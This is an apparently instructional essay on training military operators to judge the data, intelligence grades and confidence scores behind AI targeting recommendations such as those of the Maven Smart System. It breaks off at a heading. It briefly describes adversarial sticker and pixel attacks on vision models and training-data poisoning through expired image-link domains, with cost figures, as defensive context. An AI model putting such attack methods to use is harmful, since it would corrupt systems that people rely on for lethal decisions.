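# Teaching operators to assess the data and conflicting intelligence behind AI recommendations

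## What operators are asked to judge

A decision support system is software that gathers data and suggests an assessment or a course of action, which a person may accept or reject. Such systems date from the 1970s, and the early ones followed decision trees that specialists wrote by hand. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers have since moved to training them on large volumes of data, so that a military system can now pick out tanks in a video feed, search intercepted calls, draft a briefing and rank a commander's options. The system's operators are the people who act on its output, approve it or pass it on, including analysts, targeting staff and commanders.

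Operators rarely see the raw data and intelligence behind a recommendation. They see something closer to a finished product, such as a building marked on a map with a label and perhaps a proposed weapon. To judge it, they have to work out what information went into it, which requires knowing how it was produced.

### From collection to the screen

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional case that the group, which investigates civilian harm in war, built with the AI Now Institute. An army's algorithms scan satellite images of an enemy town and flag twelve sites of unusual activity in a month. At one of them, unmarked trucks come and go from a disused community centre. Suppose a targeting officer now receives a recommendation to treat the building as a weapons store.

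The first errors enter at collection. A satellite photographs the building on some days and misses others, and a tarpaulin or a decoy can make its images misleading. Someone on an intercepted call mentions "the centre", and a tired linguist has to decide which centre. A local informant reports crates, but he may have heard about them from a cousin. A picture on social media shows armed men at the gate but is two years old. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also points to the less visible problem that the data lean towards whatever the available sensors can pick up and whatever the enemy wants them to pick up. A street may look quiet only because no camera covers it.

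These items then go into databases, where the building has an entry with a category, coordinates and sometimes the date when someone last checked it. An entry can become wrong because the building changes and nobody updates it. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that US Central Command's preliminary assessment found this kind of fault behind the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Two places with similar names can also end up under one entry. Converting a file to another format can remove its provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from, when it was collected and what was done to it.

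Next, one model labels the vehicles in the images and another searches the text. A vision model trained on wrongly labelled pictures will repeat those mistakes, and one trained on desert roads may do badly in a wet town with narrow streets, a problem CSET calls a context shift. Language models can also produce confident false statements, along with invented justifications for them. The software then combines the results, and it may count one observation as two if the informant's report and the social media post both go back to the same rumour.

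"Trucks at night" becomes "weapons store" only at this point. The step is larger than it looks because it moves from describing what a sensor recorded to making a claim about what people are doing and why. CSET warns that predictions about human behaviour lack the accurate models and direct observations that support predictions based on physical laws.

The last errors come from the display, which has room for a box, a label and possibly a score, but probably not for the linguist's doubt about which centre the caller meant. Wood and colleagues add that the way a system frames a choice can distort the decision, so an officer who sees three ranked strike options may never consider waiting.

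### The Maven Smart System

The best-known decision support system in military use is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to sort drone footage. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the system in detail in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Maven puts imagery, radar, signals intelligence and documents on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown a good deal. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite or drone video with a yellow box. Within the same program, a user can confirm the label, compare the aircraft or missiles within reach by time,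 distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result.

Language models sit on top of this, answering questions in plain English and looking for patterns across thousands of detections. Until 2026 the model was Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon began removing it after a dispute over the terms of use, and CSIS could not establish which company's model would replace it. The change matters for training because what operators have learned about one model's typical mistakes may not hold for the next.

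Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it later had roughly 80,000, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. NATO bought a version in 2025. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense wrote that Maven would become a program of record, meaning that it gets its own lasting place in the defence budget.

CSIS holds that Maven speeds up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its evidence for the speed is striking. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. But CSIS gives no evidence for the rigour, and no figure for how often the yellow boxes are wrong or how often users catch the errors. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled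 that his people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. The software now does most of the gathering. Analysts who assemble a picture by hand handle each source along the way, but those who start from Maven's map have to go back deliberately to look at the sources.

Maven's largest known test came in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures that Al-Monitor (2026) cites. Klare gives a White House total of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. Senior officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons for them. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central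 Command, said that AI tools did in seconds what had taken hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

Little else is public. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) said in March that it was unclear how, and to what extent, US forces were using Maven and similar tools. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how the system had performed. Neither CSIS nor Klare gives the number of recommendations staff rejected or the minutes they spent on each, the two figures that would show how substantial human review was. The daily totals cannot replace these figures because outsiders do not know how many reviewers shared the work. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), Oliverio reports that critics told a Washington hearing in September that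 AI targeting may move faster than people can check it. They may well be right, but the published figures are not enough to establish it.

### Data, inference and contradiction

In the community centre example, the officer has three things to find out. The first is whether the data are sound, which depends on whether the image shows this building, this month, and whether the informant saw the crates himself. The second is whether the conclusion follows from the data. Even if trucks arrive at night and men unload crates, the building could hold flour rather than weapons. The third is whether any other intelligence contradicts the conclusion, such as word from an aid agency that displaced families moved in last week.

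A recommendation can pass any two of these checks and fail the third. The system may draw a poor inference from a perfect image, or draw the inference an experienced analyst would from a photograph that is a year out of date. Keeping the checks separate helps because the officer has to look in a different place for each. An officer who doubts the data goes back to the original item and its provenance. An officer who doubts the inference needs to consider other explanations of the same facts and have some idea of how often the system has been right about similar places. To find a contradiction, the officer usually has to look outside the recommendation.

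That last search is harder with a system that combines many sources. The aid agency's report may be in a database that Maven does not read. Or Maven may have read the report but given it little weight against a dozen vehicle detections, in which case the officer sees a high-confidence label and no sign of the disagreement.

CSET also asks whether a system's training data support its conclusions. That is a good question for people who buy or test the software, but an officer on shift can hardly inspect millions of training images. The officer can more usefully ask whether anyone has tested the system on similar targets in similar places.

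### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of doing one's own checks. It produces errors of commission, where operators follow wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on the community centre when it is full of families. It also produces errors of omission, where operators miss a problem because the system did not flag it, such as a rocket launcher two streets away with no yellow box around it. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that automation bias could make the approval of targets "a mere formality".

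Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which the operator rejects the system's correct advice in favour of a worse judgement, often after seeing the system fail. Rejecting advice is not a safe default in war, because a launcher that a sceptical officer dismisses can fire that evening.

Appropriate reliance lies between over-reliance and under-reliance, and means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. It is hard to train for because the obvious lesson, "trust the machine less", leads operators to reject more advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. In a hypothetical example, a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. An operator who accepts them all makes 10 errors. If a course on the dangers of AI persuades the operator to reject one recommendation in five, but gives no help in choosing which, the operator will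 on average reject 18 good recommendations and 2 bad ones. With the 8 bad ones still accepted, that makes 26 errors. If the course instead taught the operator to recognise 8 of the 10 bad ones, and the operator also rejected 5 good ones by mistake, the total would be 7.

Counting errors this way gives them all equal weight, though some do more harm than others. If a wrongful strike is far worse than a missed target, the sceptical operator with 26 errors may still do less harm than the trusting one with 10. How much worse it is depends on the mission, and a commander can reasonably ask for more caution in a crowded town than at sea. But that caution trades one kind of error for another without improving the operator's skill.

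Training against one form of automation bias could increase the other, errors of omission. An officer who has learned to check every yellow box carefully has less time for the parts of the picture with no box.

### Who requires the training

Two official texts matter most. The first is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding commitments that the United States launched in 2023 and more than fifty states have endorsed. Its November 2023 wording says that states should train the personnel who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand what the systems can and cannot do, so that they can make judgements that fit the context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". This includes a general who approves the use of a system but never uses it personally.

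The other text, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), binds US forces. It requires the military services to certify that they have trained operators to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The services must also set up and periodically review training so that operators and commanders understand "the functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy" in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. If an autonomous weapon needs approval from the top of the department, senior officials must verify that adequate training exists before the weapon is fielded.

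It is doubtful that any of this applies to the people who use Maven, because the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as cueing targets to an operator and prioritizing them, which is much of what Maven does, but only when those functions are part of a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues for closing this gap by treating the targeting software as a weapon system in its own right.

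On 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the directive every year after that. Just Security, a law and policy site, still described the update as pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. In the same memorandum, the president ordered an "AI for National Security Curriculum" within 120 days, to train staff to use AI in line with official guidance and keep them informed of its capabilities and limitations. He neither reaffirmed the Political Declaration nor withdrew from it. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a defence bill the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June stresses human judgement and ultimate human responsibility, while urging the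 Pentagon to make the most of the technology.

The Declaration, the 2023 directive and the memorandum all require training, but none sets a syllabus, a number of hours, an exercise that trainees must complete or a standard for passing. A service could comply with a slide presentation or a month of hard practice. The Pentagon also has few people to fill in the detail. According to an audit covered by Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, its office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan were still incomplete by April. CSET has proposed firmer rules, under which operators who take part in lethal operations would sit examinations for a formal qualification suited to their role, and units that use these systems would be recertified at regular intervals.

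## Checking the data behind a recommendation

The targeting officer in the community centre example sees a label on a map and has to find out whether the data behind it are sound. Officers can learn to check the data in a fixed order: how old each item is, where it came from, what nobody collected, whether the labels are right, whether present conditions resemble those in which developers trained and tested the model, and whether an enemy has staged the scene or tampered with the data. They check age first because it takes seconds to read and can be enough to stop a recommendation, and leave deception until last because it tends to show up as an oddity in one of the earlier answers.

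An operator can answer only part of each question from the screen. For the rest, somebody, usually a data engineer, has to look in the system's files and logs.

| Check | What the operator can see | What only a data engineer can see | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | The date on the image or report, if the display has one | Whether that date marks collection, upload or the last edit | An entry dated this month that rests on a photograph from 2018 |
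| Provenance | The name of the source or sensor, perhaps a link to the original | The log of copies, conversions and edits | "Multiple sources", with no link to any of them |
| Coverage | Which feeds are on the map and when a satellite last passed | Feeds that have failed and databases the system does not read | Satellite passes only at midday, for a claim about trucks at night |
| Labelling | The label and the picture beneath it | Who labelled the training pictures, and how often they disagreed | "Military truck" on a lorry with no markings |
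| Match with training and testing | Today's weather, season, terrain and camera angle | The conditions in the training and test data, with error rates for each | A model tested only in dry country, now in use over a wet town |
| Deception and tampering | Items that look staged, or a sudden jump in detections | Altered files, failed integrity checks, shifts in the incoming data | Detections double overnight and nobody can explain why |

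An officer on shift does not have time to check everything in the third column. But much of it changes slowly, so an engineer can brief officers on it in advance, for example by listing the databases that the system does not read.

### The age of a record

A record can carry several dates. Operators need the one that shows when someone last confirmed its content against new evidence, because even correcting the spelling of a street name can make a ten-year-old entry look recent.

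Old records are common. US target data in Syria in the mid-2010s were sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times. The central US targeting database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

Suppose 3 per cent of sites of a given type change use each year. A record that was right at the start has a 0.97 chance of still being right after one year and a 0.97 × 0.97 chance after two. After seven years, the reported age of the imagery behind the Minab strike, the chance is 0.97^7, or about 81 per cent. Of 1,000 such records, about 190 would be wrong.

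The 3 per cent is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. These are the numbers of wrong records per 1,000 at four rates of change:

| Share of sites that change use each year | After 2 years | After 7 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 7 | 10 | 20 |
| 1% | 20 | 68 | 96 | 182 |
| 3% | 59 | 192 | 263 | 456 |
| 10% | 190 | 522 | 651 | 878 |

"Wrong" here means only that the site's use has changed. A barracks that became a depot is still a military site, so not every wrong record would lead to a wrongful strike.

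The table also shows why one age limit for all records is a poor rule. Suppose 0.1 per cent of runways and 10 per cent of rented warehouses change use each year. Under a two-year limit, analysts would accept two-year-old warehouse records, although 190 in 1,000 would be wrong. They would also reject seven-year-old runway records, of which only 7 in 1,000 would be wrong, and spend time rechecking runways that they could have spent on warehouses.

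A better rule sets the maximum age of the data according to the share of errors that a commander will tolerate. If the yearly rate of change is r and the commander accepts 5 per cent, the limit in years is ln(0.95) / ln(1 − r). That gives about 51 years at 0.1 per cent, five years at 1 per cent, 20 months at 3 per cent and six months at 10 per cent. The commander could set a stricter limit where a mistake would kill more people.

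No armed force appears to have published the rates at which its records become outdated, but a service could estimate them by checking a random sample of old records against new images. If 38 out of 200 seven-year-old records were wrong, the rate would be about 3 per cent a year. The service would have to repeat the check once fighting began, because a peacetime rate will probably be too low when war empties schools and fills community centres with displaced families.

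A new satellite image helps most when the officer compares it with older ones. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* makes this point about Minab, where reviewers who did not make that comparison would have had little reason to doubt the record.

### Provenance and coverage

The simplest test of provenance is whether the officer can open the original item. A cropped photograph, for example, may leave out a street sign showing that the building is the wrong one.

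Engineers can add further checks. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand recommend recording every change to the data in a signed log that users can add to but not rewrite. They also recommend cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file's contents, and if anyone alters the file, the code no longer matches. A hash can show that a photograph is the same one that entered the system, but not that its caption was correct at the time.

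The agencies give a similar warning about content credentials, which are signed metadata about who made an image and how they edited it. Credentials help establish where a file came from, but not whether its content is true. An officer who sees a green tick beside an image needs to know whether the tick refers to the image's origin or its truth.

Coverage is harder to check, because the officer has to think of things that are not on the screen. In a US Air Force experiment, AI software wrote attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), but some of the plans would not have worked. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes the general who described the test as saying that a plan could, for example, pair a target with an infrared-guided weapon without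 taking account of cloud. Such a plan would fail for lack of a weather report even if all the data about the target and the weapon were correct.

An empty search result doesn't mean that nobody has relevant information. The Decoder reports that at least two US intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative target database. So the officer should ask what evidence would exist if the recommendation were wrong, and whether anyone could have collected it. If families had moved into the community centre, there might be washing on the roof and children at the gate by day. If the satellite passed over only once that month, in heavy cloud, the absence of children from its images is very weak evidence that no families live there.

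### Labels and conditions

People have to label thousands of pictures before most vision models can learn from them. In *The Battle with Data*, Whitty (2022), a US Marine Corps officer, points out that commercial developers could draw on huge numbers of labelled photographs of stop signs or birds, while correctly labelled military sensor data are often scarce. An operator cannot see the training labels but can check the label on the screen, preferably by describing the picture before reading the label. If the operator describes "four lorries, no markings, tarpaulins" and the label includes the word "military", that word is based on something other than what the operator saw in the picture, and the operator should find out what.

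Even a model with good labels can fail when conditions change. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described one such failure, which Defense One covered in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program had worked with data from a sensor that viewed a single missile from an oblique angle. When testers fed it data from a different sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time.

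Weather can have a similar effect. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, published by Bloomberg in 2024, that put Maven's accuracy at about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Maven has changed a good deal since then, so these figures don't indicate its present accuracy, but they show why an overall average is of little use to an officer working in snow.

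Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, propose that military buyers rate a system's data before fielding it. Their questions include whether the data cover day and night, different terrains and enemy tactics, and what gaps the developers already know about. A system with uneven results could still enter service with a caveat, such as an instruction not to use it in a particular condition. Operators can act on such a caveat in seconds if someone tells them about it. Whitty also suggests that units track how recently a model was retrained and retested, as they track whether a technician's qualifications are current.

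### Deception and tampering

Deception changes the scene in front of the sensor, while tampering changes the data after the sensor records it. File checks catch only tampering, so a genuine photograph of an inflatable tank will pass every hash check.

Whitty describes two ways researchers have caused vision systems to make errors. In one, they put stickers on a stop sign, and the system misread it though a person would still have recognised it. In the other, they changed an image's pixels so slightly that it looked the same to the human eye. An operator looking at the picture might notice the stickers but could not notice the altered pixels. In war, simpler methods may work. Whitty suggests that consistent camouflage, or an unusual way of deploying a weapon, could make a vehicle differ enough from the examples in the training data.

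An attacker can also corrupt a model's training data, which engineers call poisoning. Some very large public image collections are lists of web links. When a linked domain expires, anyone can buy it and replace the pictures. According to the NSA guidance, an effective attack of this kind costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. No officer could detect this on shift, so the people who choose and test the models have to guard against it.

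Innocent changes in data can look much like an attack. Data drift is the gradual divergence of incoming data from the data a model was trained on. The agencies' rule of thumb is that slow change suggests drift, while abrupt and dramatic change suggests an attack. This rule is useful but will sometimes be wrong. The agencies list a switch from miles to kilometres somewhere upstream as a cause of drift, and that change would be abrupt but not malicious. A patient attacker could also make small changes over months.

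If detections around the community centre double overnight, the officer should hold the recommendation, check several of the new detections by eye and report the jump to an engineer. The officer should not wait for proof of an attack, because a broken data feed can put a strike in the wrong place just as easily.

### What a confidence score leaves out

Many systems attach a confidence score to each label. The score reflects how strongly the model's calculations favour that label, given the input. It does not measure whether the input is recent, complete or genuine. For example, a model can correctly label a ten-year-old image "military trucks outside a warehouse" with a score of 98 per cent, although the building is now a clinic.

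The earlier arithmetic shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the score is accurate, so there is a 98 per cent chance that the image shows what the label describes, and such sites change use at 3 per cent a year. The chance that the label still describes the building is then about 0.98 × 0.74, or 72 per cent, but the officer sees a score of 98. Any doubt about the image's location would lower the true figure further without changing the score.

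A score can also be wrong about the image itself. Engineers call scores calibrated if, among all the labels with a score of 90 per cent, about 90 per cent are correct. Calibration can fail when conditions change, as it did in Simpson's example. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence score was 90 per cent. Simpson blamed the training data.

When one model has processed similar images taken in similar conditions, an officer can still use the scores to decide which detections to look at first, starting with the lowest. But a high score does not replace the checks on age and conditions, because those checks determine whether the score is meaningful.

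### Pfaff's three kinds of fit

The six checks work better for claims about the present, such as what a building contains, than for forecasts and plans. Pfaff (2026) explains why in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph. If a model marks a tank, a person can look for it in the sensor data, but nobody can look up whether a proposed plan will work. Even the outcome is not conclusive evidence of whether the plan was a good choice, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful plan may have rested on a chance correlation.

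Pfaff therefore proposes to judge the whole arrangement of people, software and data by how well it fits the environment in which it operates. His shorter article *From Reliability to Fit* (2026) defines three kinds of fit:

- Representational fit is how well the system detects, organises and presents relevant information, without excessive cost or overload. The monograph gives it six measures, including accuracy at the right level of detail and how clearly the system shows uncertainty.
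- Inferential fit is how plausible and coherent the resulting explanations are, and how well they suit the situation and guide action. It has four measures. To score plausibility, staff list competing hypotheses and mark how well each one explains, ignores or contradicts the evidence.
- Output and adaptive fit is whether those explanations lead to good, timely decisions and whether the system improves with feedback. It has three measures.

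Staff would score all 13 measures in every decision cycle and watch how the scores change.

An operator could not do this under time pressure. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) repeats reports that Israeli intelligence staff in Gaza at times spent 20 seconds verifying a target from the Lavender system before authorising a strike. That would leave about a second and a half for each of the thirteen scores. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* describes a US Air Force aim of hitting 1,000 targets an hour. At that pace, 20 people who divided the targets between them and did nothing else would have 72 seconds for each target, or less than six seconds per score.

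Even with more time, operators could not fully check how well a system detects anomalies, because they lack some of the data. Pfaff suggests measuring this with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the system's alerts that are real) with recall (the share of real anomalies that it finds). Suppose a system raises 40 alerts, of which 30 are real, and misses another 20 anomalies. Its precision is 75 per cent, its recall is 60 per cent, and its F1 score is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67. An officer on shift can investigate the 40 alerts but cannot count the 20 misses. Pfaff also accepts that nobody can fully assess a decision's quality until after it has been carried out.

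It makes more sense for a staff to do the scoring between operations, with an engineer present. An operator could use a much shorter version, checking only whether the picture is current and its gaps are visible, what else could explain the same facts, and how recent recommendations of this kind turned out. Even this shorter version is not known to improve decisions, since Pfaff's measures are a proposal and not the result of a trial.

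Pfaff's idea that systems should achieve "cognitive resonance" could do harm in a classroom. He takes the term from Putnoki and Orosz, who define it as the match between a system's recommendations and the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. An officer who already suspects the community centre would find a recommendation to strike it highly resonant. Pfaff warns that trust based on experience can reinforce people's biases, and trainees should hear that warning when they learn the term.

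### Documentation and the operator's display

Most of the answers an operator needs are documented somewhere. Metadata record facts about a single item, such as when and where a camera took a picture. A datasheet, or data statement, describes a whole dataset, including how people collected it and what it leaves out. A model card describes the model's purpose, test results and known limits. The NSA guidance treats missing metadata as a risk in its own right, because people struggle to interpret data correctly without them. It recommends that organisations check that metadata are complete before they train a model.

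That guidance is advice, but the US Marine Corps issued a directive on 2 December 2026 that assigns responsibility for 26 areas of its data, as Harper (2026) describes in *Marine Corps issues edict on data domains and stewardship*. Senior officers must appoint data stewards, who will track the data's availability, quality and latency (the delay before data reach the user). The stewards must also make approved datasets and their metadata available on shared platforms such as Maven. Anyone who wants to connect an original source directly to another application will need a waiver, through a process intended to preserve the data's lineage, or provenance.

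The duties Harper lists should make it easier for an engineer to answer an operator's questions. But they apply to the people who manage the data, and none of them covers what a targeting officer sees. For example, a data steward could record an accurate collection date that never appears on the officer's map.

When a display omits the date, an officer can easily take an old record for a current one. Training can teach officers to treat a missing date as a sign that the record may be out of date. If sites change use at 3 per cent a year and an undated record is equally likely to be any age up to 20 years, the chance that it is wrong is about one in four, which is high enough to justify asking for the date. Asking helps less when every record on the screen lacks a date, because officers would halt the work by querying them all and would still be guessing if they queried none.

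The lasting fix is to change the display so that it shows the date of last confirmation beside the label, links to the original item and warns when conditions fall outside those tested. If a unit cannot change its software, an engineer can update a one-page list for each shift, showing which feeds are down, which databases the system does not read and which conditions the model has not been tested in.

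## Grading sources and reports

A file can be recent, complete and free of tampering and still contain a lie or an honest mistake, so an officer also needs to know how far to trust whoever supplied it. NATO forces grade sources and reports with a letter and a number, such as B2. The letter grades source reliability, which is how much trust a source deserves given its record and access. The number grades information credibility, which is how likely a report is to be true, whoever supplied it. People often call the system the Admiralty code because British naval intelligence developed it in the Second World War.

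### The two scales

Dragos, in *STANAG 2511*, gives the definitions from NATO's 2003 standard on intelligence reports. In shortened form they are:

| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed by other sources: certainly comes from a different source than the existing information |
| B | Usually reliable: successful in the past, with some doubt in a particular case | 2 | Probably true: perhaps not independent, but earlier reports make it likely enough |
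| C | Fairly reliable: used occasionally, deserves some confidence | 3 | Possibly true: too little confirmation, but no conflict with the target's known behaviour |
| D | Not usually reliable: wrong more often than not | 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with earlier reports or known behaviour |
| E | Unreliable: past use shows that it deserves no confidence | 5 | Improbable: contradicts earlier reports outright, or conflicts sharply with known behaviour |
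| F | Reliability cannot be judged: no past use | 6 | Truth cannot be judged: nothing to compare it with |

F and 6 mean that the grader has no basis for a judgement. They are not the lowest grades, and an F source may turn out to be excellent. Under the standard, graders should consider the letter and the number independently.

*A Semantic-Based Model to Assess Information for Intelligence* (2012) points out that the credibility scale is flawed because its grades do not all measure the same property. Grade 1 depends on where a report came from, while grades 4 and 5 depend on whether it fits what analysts already believe. If two independent sources report the same very surprising thing, the second report qualifies as both a 1 and a 5.

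### Grading three reports

Suppose an informant says that he watched men carry rockets into the community centre on Tuesday night. His handler has used him for three years, and most of his checkable reports were right, so he gets a B. No source known to be independent has reported rockets, which rules out a 1. A social media post makes the same claim, but it may repeat his story, and without it the earlier reports are too thin to justify a 2. His account does fit the known pattern of trucks at night, so the report is a B3. If he admits that his cousin saw the rockets and he didn't, the grader should grade the cousin instead. Nobody has used the cousin before, so the letter becomes F.

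The second report, from an aid agency whose field worker says displaced families moved into the building last week, is graded F4. The letter is F because the army has never used the agency as a source. The number is 4 because the report tends to conflict with earlier reports about the site, though it does not contradict them outright, since a building can hold both families and rockets.

The aid agency's report may be the most important one in the file, even though its F4 grade makes it look like one to ignore. It gets a 4 only because the reports about weapons arrived first. If it had arrived before them, the informant's report would have been the one in conflict. Trainees should learn to treat a 4 or a 5 as a reason to check, because the grade records a disagreement without showing which side is wrong.

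In the third report, a man on an intercepted call says that "the boxes go to the centre". The recording is genuine and the equipment has a long record of working, which suggests an A. But nobody knows who the man is, which suggests an F. The recording shows only that someone spoke these words. If the question is whether the boxes went to the centre, the speaker is the source. F3 is the better grade, because the speaker is unknown and the call fits the pattern without confirming much.

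### How officers assign and read the grades

The earliest field evidence comes from a US Army exercise that Baker, McKendry and Mace studied in the 1960s. Samet (1975) summarises their results in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*. Fewer than half of the reports carried grades. Of the graded reports, 87 per cent had a letter and number that matched (A1, B2, C3 and so on down to F6), and B2 alone made up 74 per cent. Irwin and Mandel suggested in 2019 that B2 is a comfortable choice because it signals that a report is useful without sounding overconfident.

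Some match between the letter and the number is expected, since reliable sources tend to supply true reports. It becomes a problem when a grader with no other evidence bases the number on the letter, and a reader then treats the two as separate evidence. The officers in Samet's study gave a report from a B source a 73 per cent chance of being true on average when it had no credibility grade, and 81 per cent when it was graded B2. A grader who turns an unconfirmed B report into a B2 therefore adds eight percentage points to the reader's estimate without adding any information. By the definitions, such a report should usually be a B3, which the officers put at 67 per cent.

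Samet tested 37 army captains who were close to finishing a military intelligence course. They imagined a report that the enemy would attack their camp the next day, and gave the probability that it was true for each combination of grades. These were their average answers, in per cent:

| Credibility | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 92 | 87 | 81 | 75 |
| 2 | 86 | 81 | 74 | 64 | 56 |
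| 3 | 74 | 67 | 60 | 48 | 40 |
| 4 | 55 | 48 | 42 | 32 | 24 |
| 5 | 38 | 31 | 25 | 19 | 14 |

A drop of one credibility grade (the number) lowered the captains' estimates about as much as a drop of two reliability grades (the letter). They gave an E1 report, a confirmed report from an unreliable source, a 75 per cent chance of being true, but gave an A5 report only 38 per cent. Ten of the 37 captains treated the two scales as independent, as the army manual required, and the other 27 expected the grades to rise and fall together.

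Individual answers varied widely around the averages, from 40 to 80 per cent for "fairly reliable" (C) and from 15 to 70 for "not usually reliable". If an analyst means 80 per cent by C and a colonel reads it as 40, their odds differ by a factor of six, and neither will notice from the letter. The captains largely agreed on the order of the combinations, with an average correlation of 0.89 between any two captains. So the code is fairly good for ranking two reports by strength but poor at conveying how strong either one is.

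In later experiments, Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, asked analysts to judge the same grades twice. Their answers were less stable for mixed grades such as A5 and E1 than for matching ones such as A1 and E5. But the two experiments had only 57 participants in total, and the scoring method tended to produce smaller errors for answers near the ends of the scale, where answers for A1 and E5 fall.

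Two larger experiments, one with 74 Canadian and British analysts and one with 175 members of the public, used a different scoring method. In both groups, error was lowest for partly mixed grades such as A3, and the 2023 data showed the same pattern after rescoring. It is therefore still unclear whether clashing grades make judgements less stable.

The same experiments gave only weak support to Samet's finding that the number outweighs the letter. The analysts rated E1 reports as more likely to be accurate than A5 reports, but their ratings of A3 and C1 reports, which Samet's captains had rated 13 points apart, did not differ significantly. The members of the public showed no significant difference for any such pair. This may be because the captains had a concrete report to think about, while the later participants saw only grades.

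The wording of the question mattered too. The analysts gave more weight to the source when asked how trustworthy the information was. An instructor who wants trainees to judge the report itself should therefore ask how likely it is to be true.

### Replacing the code or keeping it

Demands for numbers are at least as old as Samet's study. In a June 1973 memorandum quoted in a history published by the CIA, Andrew Marshall, then working on intelligence for the National Security Council, called the existing ways of conveying uncertainty "unsatisfactory". He attached a paper from the RAND research institute on how to express uncertainty, largely in numbers.

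Samet proposed replacing both grades with one probability that the report is true, based on everything known about it, including its source. Staff would still record each source's performance, and might keep separate records for the different kinds of information it supplies. Of the 37 captains, 21 favoured a single scale. But Samet also recognised that such a scale would be demanding, because about 70 per cent of the reports graded at 70 per cent should turn out to be true. In war, staff often never find out whether a report was true.

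Icard (2024), in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*, keeps two dimensions but treats credibility as primary and reliability as an adjustment to it. Icard's related grid classes sources as honest, imprecise or dishonest and content as true, indeterminate or false, and describes each of the nine combinations. These descriptions could reduce guesswork, but honesty is an odd quality to grade in a radar or a vision model.

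The argument for keeping the code is mostly practical. Allied staffs already know it and can read a grade such as B2 without translation. *Admiralty Scale* also provides the grades as tags that software can store and display. Researchers have not shown that a replacement works better, and those who ran the two larger experiments listed a comparison with Icard's scheme as future work.

Officers who have used the scales may still not know the definitions well. Samet's captains could supply only 64 per cent of the missing words in the official definitions, and those who had used the scales before scored 71 per cent. A decision aid may not help much either. In a follow-up study by Baker and Mace, officers on an intelligence course differed from the instructors' answer about one time in seven on reliability and about half the time on credibility, and a flow chart of simple questions did not improve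 their grading.

It is probably most sensible to keep the code and add what it leaves out. Writing "B3, about 65 per cent, one eyewitness, no confirmation" takes a few seconds longer than writing "B3", but it gives an instructor details to compare across a class.

### What US directives require

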